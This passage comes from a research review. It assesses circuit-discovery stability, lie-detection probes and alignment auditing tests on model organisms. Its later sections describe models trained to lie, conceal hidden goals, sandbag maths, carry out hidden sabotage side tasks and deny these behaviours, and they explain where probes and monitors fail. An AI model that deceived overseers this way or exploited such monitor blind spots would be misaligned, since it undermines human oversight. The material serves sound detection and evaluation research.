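Analysts have to choose how to estimate edge scores, how to combine them across inputs, and what to substitute for a disabled edge's activations. On Greater-Than with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed the last two settings at once. They combined scores by median instead of sum, and replaced activations with values from the corrupted prompt instead of averages. The new circuit had 10 edges, compared with 28 in the old one, and the two shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two circuits' answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so neither circuit is clearly better by this measure.

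A low index can also come from a difference in size alone. On IOI with the base Llama model, one pair of settings gave circuits of 7 and 448 edges, with an index of only 0.016. That equals 7/448, so the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. Also reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that appear in the larger one can distinguish the two cases. That share is 100% here and 30% in the Greater-Than example.

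Counting how often each edge appears is more useful than reporting a single index. Across 330 circuits found for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The search is therefore far from random, but most of the edges in any one circuit depend on the settings.

Mahale varied seven kinds of choice on IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. Differences in circuit size again partly explain the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18% of all pairs, and their index cannot exceed 0.001.

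Mahale also compared circuits of the same size more coarsely, by whether they lie mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the model. Pairs of circuits differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. Real circuits therefore carry some information, but two analysts with defensible settings would still disagree fairly often about roughly where in the network the task happens. These figures come from one model and one task, and they exclude the 52% of combinations that produced no circuit.

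### A steadier way to score edges

Errors in the estimated scores cause part of the instability, and better estimates can reduce them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces one such error to EAP-IG, which multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation changed at a constant rate from one prompt to the other.

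Their counterexample, scaled up to give round numbers, has two edges and three equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The first edge's activation changes by 1, 3 and 1, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1, so its true effect is 1×1 + 3×0 + 1×1 = 2. The second edge's activation changes by 3 at each step with a gradient of 1/3, so its true effect is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 for the first edge and 9 × 1/3 = 3 for the second. It therefore ranks the less important edge higher, and keeps that edge if the circuit has room for only one.

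Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each step's movement by that step's gradient and then adds the products, which recovers 2 and 3. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks edges correctly and the EAP-IG formula does not always do so. Real networks are not simple sums, so the proof supports CEAP but does not guarantee that it ranks their edges correctly.

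Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared circuits found on four samples of 1,000 inputs, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. They used four models up to Pythia-2.8B and the same three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples more than EAP-IG's or about as much, and they were not consistently more or less faithful. CEAP takes no more compute than EAP-IG, which makes it a sensible default, but it reduces only the noise from estimating scores, not the variation from real differences between inputs.

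### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 inputs to see how the circuits differed. The inputs came from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no overlap across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for indirect object identification and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

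A circuit found on one template can make the wrong answer more likely on a prompt from another template. On one subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 12 percentage points more probability than singular ones. When Wu, Tonin and Cevher ran that prompt through a circuit found on a differently worded prompt, singular verbs got 22 points more than plural ones. The Jaccard index between the circuits found on the two prompts was 0.13. This is only one pair of prompts, but the reversal resembles what happens with anti-steerable inputs, where a steering vector shifts the output in the opposite direction from the one intended.

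They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited, but this goes further than their evidence. Their SVA dataset defines 30 templates, yet the circuits fell into two clear groups, so a few circuits might cover a very large number of wordings. To test this, researchers could group the circuits from some templates and check whether circuits from new templates fall into the same groups.

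Near-zero overlap between templates seems hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase. Wu, Tonin and Cevher even cite an earlier version of their paper for the claim that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically. Differences between models cannot fully explain the gap, because both groups studied IOI in GPT-2 small, where the paraphrase overlap was 0.89. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports the template result for that model. Its circuits for individual IOI prompts split by the order of the names, with "Anna and Tom" in one group and "Tom and Anna" in the other. In Gemma, the circuits did not follow the templates consistently.

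The choice of task and wording probably matters more. Templates differed most clearly on SVA, which Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. They do not describe how they paraphrased the other tasks, and they may have only replaced a few words, which is a much milder change than reordering the names. Their circuits were also small, with about 20 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, while Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared IOI circuits of about 6,000 edges in the same model. All templates could share the strongest 20 edges even if they do not share most of the rest.

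Pooling could produce the same contrast even with identical prompts. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset rely on one set of ten edges and the other half rely on ten different edges. The circuits for two prompts from different halves would have an overlap of 0. But averaging over the whole dataset would select all twenty edges, and averaging over a paraphrased dataset with the same mixture would select the same twenty, giving an overlap of 1. That overlap of 1 would show that the average is repeatable, even though individual prompts rely on different edges.

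In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) built a dataset from equal parts arithmetic and entity binding, an unrelated task that asks the model what a given box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits. High faithfulness or stability on a pooled dataset therefore doesn't rule out two separate mechanisms.

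Nobody has yet compared pooled and per-template circuits using the same paraphrases, model and circuit size, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes. The practical choice for an analyst is to find a circuit for each template as well as for the whole dataset, and to report the overlap between templates separately from the overlap between resamples.

### When a bad score comes from the denominator

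The spread in faithfulness between individual inputs can look even worse than the spread in edges. For one SVA template in GPT-2 small, most inputs had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20 (0 is perfect). Averaging over unlike inputs could not have caused this, because Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit for each input.

They found that extreme scores usually came from inputs on which the full model's output hardly changed between the clean and corrupted prompts. Faithfulness divides by that change, so when it is close to zero, even a small error produces a huge ratio. The made-up example below shows how this can mislead. "Effect" means the change in the logit gap from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

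| Input | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Absolute error | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| D | 3.00 | −0.50 | 3.50 | 1.17 |

Input C has by far the worst unfaithfulness, although its absolute error is the smallest of the four. The serious failure is D, where the full model has a strong effect and the circuit has a weak one in the opposite direction. The mean unfaithfulness is 2.85. Removing D raises it to 3.42, while removing the harmless C lowers it to 0.47.

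Wu, Tonin and Cevher recommend adding up the effects before dividing. For the four inputs, the circuit's effects total 5.02 and the full model's total 9.02, so unfaithfulness is 1 − 5.02/9.02, or 0.44. Without C it is 0.47, and without D it is 0.08, so the measure responds to the right input. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so a circuit that overshoots by 1 on one input and undershoots by 1 on another would appear perfectly faithful. Dividing the total absolute error by the total effect avoids this and gives 4.4/9.02, or 0.49, for the inputs in the table.

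They support the explanation with two correlations. As the full model's effect got smaller, unfaithfulness tended to rise but the absolute error tended to fall. If the circuits really were failing on inputs where the full model's effect was small, the absolute error should have been large there. The pattern generally held across templates for the three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For Greater-Than, it appeared in the absolute error only after they left out the inputs with the largest effects.

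The small denominator is only part of the explanation. When the model's effect is weak, edges outside the circuit also contribute a larger share of it, so the circuit misses proportionally more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute this to the most important edges, whose contributions grow and shrink with the effect much more than those of minor edges. Missing a larger share of a near-zero effect rarely matters in practice, though.

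This removes much of the alarm from the 2024 finding that circuits with good averages have terrible scores on some inputs. It does not show that every bad score is harmless, and someone with a bad tail in their own results can check it as follows:

1. Plot each input's unfaithfulness against the size of the full model's effect. If the worst scores all have effects near zero, suspect the denominator.
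2. Plot the absolute error against the same effect. Bad scores with ordinary absolute errors are artefacts, while those with large absolute errors are real failures.
3. Count how often the circuit and the full model prefer different answers, leaving out inputs on which the model has almost no preference.
4. Recalculate the overall score from totals. Then repeat the original calculation without inputs below a minimum effect, chosen before looking at the results, and report how many inputs this removes.

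Repeating the first plot at several circuit sizes also helps. The input with a score of about 20 had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with 31 edges, but around 80 at a larger size. A small circuit can match the model on one input by chance, so a good score on a single input is weak evidence too. Input C in the table isn't evidence for or against the circuit, because the model barely shows the behaviour there.

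### Whether a task has one circuit

If a task has several valid circuits, low overlap between the circuits found in different runs does not necessarily mean that any of them is wrong. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Each produced the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero.

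Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95%, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Searches can therefore find different sets of edges that still work.

It is harder to tell whether the model uses all these circuits. Chen and colleagues believe the circuits are active together in normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit's edges and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though the rest still contained 93% of the second circuit. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the experimenter switches off the edges around it. In the second case, the search has found a subnetwork that can do the task but hasn't shown how the model does it. Their measure of success is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank the right name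 above the wrong one.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found different circuits that appear to do the same thing. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the words were. The resulting 75 circuits had different edges, but circuits found with common words generally worked on rare words and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference in mechanism, since they did so in small models that had learned two separate mechanisms.

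Mahale disputes that the IOI circuits in his study are interchangeable in this way. Pairs of circuits got the same prompts right barely more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy. But accuracy at the smallest sizes was only about 51%, close to guessing between two names. Circuits that cannot do the task would not be expected to get the same prompts right, so the low overlap is weak evidence that working circuits use different mechanisms.

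Rai and colleagues ran the broadest test, making variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task, covering 136 pairs in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In 43 pairs both circuits worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit counted as working if its faithfulness fell by no more than sampling noise could explain, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen, the faithfulness of a circuit for recalling the first item in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

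The results also depended on the task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence worked in both directions, which fits what Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying, but most entity-binding pairs worked in only one. A single circuit therefore describes some simple tasks reasonably well but others poorly, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Overlap did not reliably predict which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both. A developer who wants to use a circuit on new kinds of prompt would learn more from a table of faithfulness scores, with a row for each template used to find a circuit and a column for each template used to test it. If a circuit scores 0.9 on "Anna and Tom" prompts and 0.3 on "Tom and Anna" prompts, it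 explains only the first kind, even if it is stable under resampling.

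## Measuring spread across kinds of lie: deception probes

A table of training sets against test sets works as well for lie-detection probes as for circuits, with kinds of lie replacing prompt templates. In published results of this sort, scores range from nearly perfect to far below chance. Some of that spread comes from the probes, and some from the difficulty of establishing that a model lied at all.

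### Training the probe and setting the alarm

The usual recipe trains on instruction pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the steps:

1. Take a simple statement of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and insert it as the model's answer.
2. Run the model on it twice, once with a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once with a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
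3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the answer except the last five.
4. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to tell from the activations which prompt the model had.

Leaving out the last five tokens keeps the probe from learning to detect whether the statement is true. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached the word that makes the statement true or false, so the two runs differ only in the instruction.

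To set the threshold, researchers usually run the probe on answers to ordinary requests from a public dataset called Alpaca and choose the score that 1% of those answers exceed. A small mistake in this step can change the reported recall. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a well-known instruction-pair probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who had reported 96% recall on a role-playing dataset. They could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold so that 1% of tokens, rather than 1% of answers, exceeded it. With the threshold corrected, recall was 73.2%. Recall falls only when the threshold rises, so the original threshold was lower than the corrected one and must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

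### What makes a false statement a lie

On the usual definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to produce the sentence by reflex. It is not lying in either case, so a lie detector that does not flag the claim is correct, but a test set that labels the claim as a lie would count this as a miss.

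Evidence of the belief therefore has to come from outside the suspect statement. One approach counts a claim as a belief if the model consistently asserts it when nothing pushes it to lie. Cooney and colleagues also require the model to know that it is lying at the moment it lies, since a probe can only read the activations from that moment. They point out that any such test is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore only contain lies that some method can already catch.

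### Liars' Bench, dataset by dataset

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open-weight models wrote the responses. They are versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma with 24 to 72 billion parameters. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that instruction-pair probes are near chance on most of the datasets when the threshold flags 1% of Alpaca answers.

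*Beyond Liars' Bench* reports AUROC for a logistic probe at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four of the datasets. The last column gives the AUROC of a probe that was trained on half of each dataset and could use any difference between that dataset's lies and its honest answers.

| Dataset | How the model lies | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Misleads the user about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
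| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Instructed deception | Gives false answers, on instruction | not tested | not tested | not tested |
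| Insider trading | Conceals an illegal trade | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Soft trigger | Answers falsely when a trigger phrase appears | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the knowledge report, the probe ranks honest answers above lies about 86% of the time, which gives it a score of 0.14. Reversing its sign would raise that score to 0.86 but lower the convincing-game score from 0.76 to 0.24. An operator would need to know which kind of lie to expect before choosing the sign.

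Results also depend on the layer, though not in a consistent direction. Moving to the later layer improves results on gender secret but lowers harm-pressure choice from above chance to well below it. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 on the knowledge report at an early layer. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranks the answers well but still catches none of the lies at the Alpaca threshold.

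Much of the trouble with the knowledge report comes from the wording of its answers. Of its 139 lies on Llama, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking only the text of each answer for such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. The AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 in the table is therefore weak evidence that the activations represent lying, because a probe could score nearly as well by detecting the phrase "I don't know".

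To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the 190 Llama responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 are lies and 112 are honest. The directions they had built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play had done well on most of the benchmark, but on these responses the three main ones scored no better than random directions could.

A different direction did better. The researchers took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserted the same denial after each, and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. It may partly reflect differences between the questions, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

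*Beyond Liars' Bench* also varies whether the lies in the training data are fabrications, exaggerations or omissions. At the earlier layer, exaggerations gave the best probe for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for the knowledge report. At the later layer, fabrications were best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure datasets. Training data with none of the three worked best on gender secret at both layers, and mixing them was never best. The experiments sampled only 1,000 of these training examples and included no significance tests, so the exact ordering may not repeat, but they show that mixing kinds of lie does not guarantee a better probe.

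### The case for targeted probes

If no training set suits every kind of lie, a developer could build a probe for the kind that matters most, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues. The paper's first experiment varied four choices across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

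Each choice's share of the variance depends on how widely the experimenter varies it, and this experiment covered only three layers. Still, anyone whose probe misses a kind of lie should probably change the instruction before collecting more facts.

The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard instruction gave an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the best type for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The gain was largest on a dataset in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. There, an instruction to give the convenient answer raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The best targeted probe reached only 0.657 on deliberate underperformance in capability tests.

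Choosing the best probe after seeing the test scores exaggerates the benefit. In one of two checks for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all the probes again on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This supports using labelled examples of the target lie to choose a probe, but someone who has such examples can train a probe on them directly, which gave an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

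The other check is closer to the case where targeting would be most useful, when a developer knows the type of deception but has no examples of it. The researchers generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them and ranked in the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Knowing the type helps, but it does not reliably identify the best probe.

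Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on a broad mix of lies across their models. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B. These results are a reason not to expect varied instructions to produce a better general detector, though they are little evidence against matching a probe to one known threat.

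### Larger models and verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tested whether lie detection gets easier as models improve, using 31 models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then prompted the model to lie in 64 different ways. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, but individual models vary a lot around this trend. For example, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.84 on both Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested, and the much weaker Llama-3.3-70B.

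The same detectors did far worse on lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. For example, some assumed that the user was a woman, and others deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. All denied the behaviour when asked. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, and excluded that reasoning from the text the probes scored.

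They also checked that the beliefs affected other tasks. When a model translates a sentence into French, the word endings can reveal which gender it assumes. In tests of this kind, their gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases on Qwen3.5-27B and 78% on Qwen3.6-27B. The Liars' Bench organism they tested did so in 49%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
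|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

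The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies but very different balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2, so at 0.52 recall exceeds the false positive rate by only 4 percentage points, and at 0.65 by 30. Thresholds set on Alpaca answers worked much better for one probe than for the other.

The drop has a different cause for each probe. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, instead of fine-tuning it, the instruction-pair probe still scored 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie either way. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop.

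### Role-play, where truth and obedience conflict

A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, half given in character and half as the ordinary assistant.

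In the basic test, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The harder test puts both answers after the same character prompt. In a further test, the true answer breaks an instruction that the false answer follows. For example, the prompt might require square brackets, with the correct answer given in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the probes.

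| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first four rows mostly rank the correct but disobedient answer as the less truthful one. In ordinary training data, true answers also tend to be obedient and likely, so training on that data doesn't teach a probe to separate these properties.

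von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on plain facts plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer, such as always answering "No" when the truth is "Yes". Adding those questions improved the score on the same-prompt test from 0.885 to 0.976. That test resembles the new training data, because its true answers are also disobedient and unlikely. The perfect score in the last column is even less surprising, as the researchers acknowledge. Neither test involves a model hiding a goal of its own.

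The new probe's scores also varied somewhat between characters. On Gemma 3 it averaged 0.900 over 15 characters in the same-prompt test, but scored only 0.693 on a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Fictional characters were the hardest for the probe on all three models.

Some of the apparent failures depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any contradiction of the assistant's normal beliefs as a lie, because users receive the same false content whether or not the model believes it in character. If a lie must instead contradict what the model believes while playing the part, a model playing a sincere flat-earther is not lying. The "did you lie?" probe scores 0.328 on the flat-earther case, so it tends to flag the true answer as the lie, which is arguably correct from the character's point of view. Anyone comparing lie detectors should check which definition the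 test labels follow.

### Probes that catch sabotage

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, each labelled by whether the final answer contradicts something in the conversation or a well-known fact. About three quarters of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. These transcripts include every combination of honest and false first answers and replies, so an earlier lie does not reveal whether the final reply is also a lie. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

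The probes are also larger. The biggest, called the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines six layers and many tokens. On Kimi K3 it has 8.1 million parameters, compared with 43,014 for a set of linear probes.

The main tests used agents carrying out tasks with tools. In half of the SHADE-Arena runs and most of the BashArena runs, the agent was also told to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe AUROC was 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions.

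These numbers measure something different from the Liars' Bench scores. The agent is following an instruction to sabotage, and its actions often reveal the sabotage, so text monitors also do well. The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, but the probes read activations that could carry traces of its secret instructions. Counting the steps before the sabotage began as negative cases partly guards against this.

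Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a reader cannot detect from the visible text, including denials from eight organisms, seven of types that Cooney and colleagues built and one new. The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms, and 63% on the one that underperforms at maths. So the results vary by family, even with the largest training set.

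The median was 90.8%, well above the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues measured for their probes. Comparing the best AUROC of 99.7% with the older balanced accuracy of 0.52 would exaggerate the improvement, because the metrics differ. Simply asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and comparing the probabilities of the two replies, gave a median of 91.3%. Much of the gain on these organisms may therefore come from the follow-up question and the way of scoring it, rather than from the new training data.

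### A high AUROC with low recall

The results for sabotage by Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena show how large the gap between AUROC and recall can be.

| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.2% |
| Small neural network, one token | 0.94 | 30.5% | 60.5% |
| Axial | 0.98 | 61.2% | 85.6% |
| Covariance probe, many tokens | 0.98 | 64.5% | 89.2% |

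Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps and 100 of them belong to a sabotage attempt. At a 1% false positive rate, each probe raises about 99 false alarms. The linear probe catches about 16 of the sabotage steps, and the covariance probe about 64.

AUROC is the area under a curve of recall against the false positive rate. The part of the curve below a 1% false positive rate can contribute at most 0.01 to that area, so AUROC depends little on recall at the low false positive rates where a monitor operates. On Qwen3.5-397B, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, yet recall at a 1% false positive rate was 21.8% for the small neural network and 73.0% for the covariance probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for these recall figures on the same steps they used for testing, so a real deployment could have more false alarms than planned.

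A recall figure can mislead without a false positive rate. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, one probe caught essentially every lie in the convincing game, but its AUROC was 0.54, which means it must also have flagged at least 46% of the honest answers.

On Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold for each dataset so that 1% of its honest answers scored above it. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models, and the best caught 47%.

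### Why the scores differ so much

The best-supported explanation is that probes learn the wrong cue. When von Klinski and colleagues changed the cue but kept the truth of the answer fixed, the scores often reversed. Changing the training data to break the link between the cue and lying largely removed the problem in those tests. Cues also account well for scores far below 0.5, which happen when a cue that accompanied lies in training accompanies honesty in the test. But the known cues don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests for specific cues, yet only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character prompt.

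Another possibility is that models represent different kinds of deception differently. The gains from targeted instructions fit this view. So do the near-perfect scores of probes trained and tested on the same dataset, although those probes could be using cues specific to that dataset. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the 16 targeted probes fell into four groups with similar scores, so there seem to be fewer distinct signals than named kinds of deception.

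Some evidence also suggests that many lies share a signal. Al Zami and colleagues trained a single probe on several kinds of lie and tested it on kinds left out of its training. On Llama, it averaged about 0.92, excluding the knowledge report. The broad training set in *Telling FIBS* provides similar evidence. These results do not support the claim that no general detector is possible, though a general detector may still miss particular kinds of lie.

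Wrong labels matter more on some datasets than others. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key for harm-pressure choice on Llama. The checker's answers differed from the key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A wrong key does not always make the label wrong, since a model can believe a false answer and lie about it. But in some of these cases, Llama may have moved from a wrong answer to a better one rather than lied.

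It is possible to work out how much damage such errors could do. Let a be the share of labelled lies that are really honest, and b the share of labelled honest answers that are really lies. A detector that gives every real lie one score and every honest answer a lower one would then have a measured AUROC of

1 − (a + b) / 2

If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect detector would score 1 − (0.34 + 0.13) / 2, or about 0.77. A probe trained on harm-pressure choice scored 0.75 to 0.82 on Mistral, so label errors could plausibly explain why nobody does better there. They cannot explain the 0.12 on the knowledge report. For a perfect detector to score that low, the two labelling error rates, a and b, would have to add up to 1.76, so almost all the labels would be reversed.

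A probe may also miss a lie because the model doesn't hold the belief that would make its answer a lie, and this is harder to rule out than a faulty answer key. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their maths model organism often does not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks about it. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. Another of their model organisms promotes a fictional company, but only to users on an enterprise plan. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those users at a 2% false positive rate, and flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

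Both results make sense if the belief is present in one context and absent in the other. But any miss could be explained away like this, so the explanation needs evidence that does not come from the probe. Even if the explanation is correct, an auditor who uses the probe in the wrong context will find no lie, although the model would still pursue the goal in another context.

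## Measuring spread across target models: auditing tools

A lie-detection probe looks for one known property, but auditors often have the harder job of finding out whether a model has a hidden behaviour without knowing what it might be. Interpretability tools could help, and researchers can test them on model organisms, whose hidden behaviour is already known. The results so far suggest that a tool's usefulness depends heavily on how the target model acquired its behaviour.

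### How an auditing test works

In an auditing test, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and give the model to an investigator who does not know what the behaviour is. The investigator has some tools and a limited budget, and succeeds by naming the behaviour. In a 2025 test, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. A human team can audit a model only once, because its members then know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat an audit many times.

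Repeated audits of a single model cannot show how much a tool's reliability varies between models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B to measure this variation. The models cover 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models trained in different ways.

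The researchers instilled the behaviour in one of two ways. They trained transcript models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and document models on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had shown the behaviour in tests. During the audit, every target model's system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4 but doesn't describe the behaviour.

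Sheshadri and colleagues found that, at this stage, document models confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and transcript models on about 9%. They therefore trained the models again, this time not to confess. One version used supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. The other used a method called KTO, which also trains on the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it reduced confessions further.

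The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In the default configuration, it could only chat with the target model and set system prompts. Each of the other 12 configurations added one tool. White-box tools read or change the target's activations, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

| Type | Tools |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prefilling (writing the first words of the target's answer); user sampling (having the target write the user's message); text completion (having the target continue raw text); reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent |
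| Scaffolded black-box | Prefilling, user sampling and text completion, with a second language model writing up to 100 varied inputs per call |
| White-box | Steering towards honesty; steering towards confession; SAE features; logit lens (turning a middle layer's activations directly into token predictions); activation oracle |

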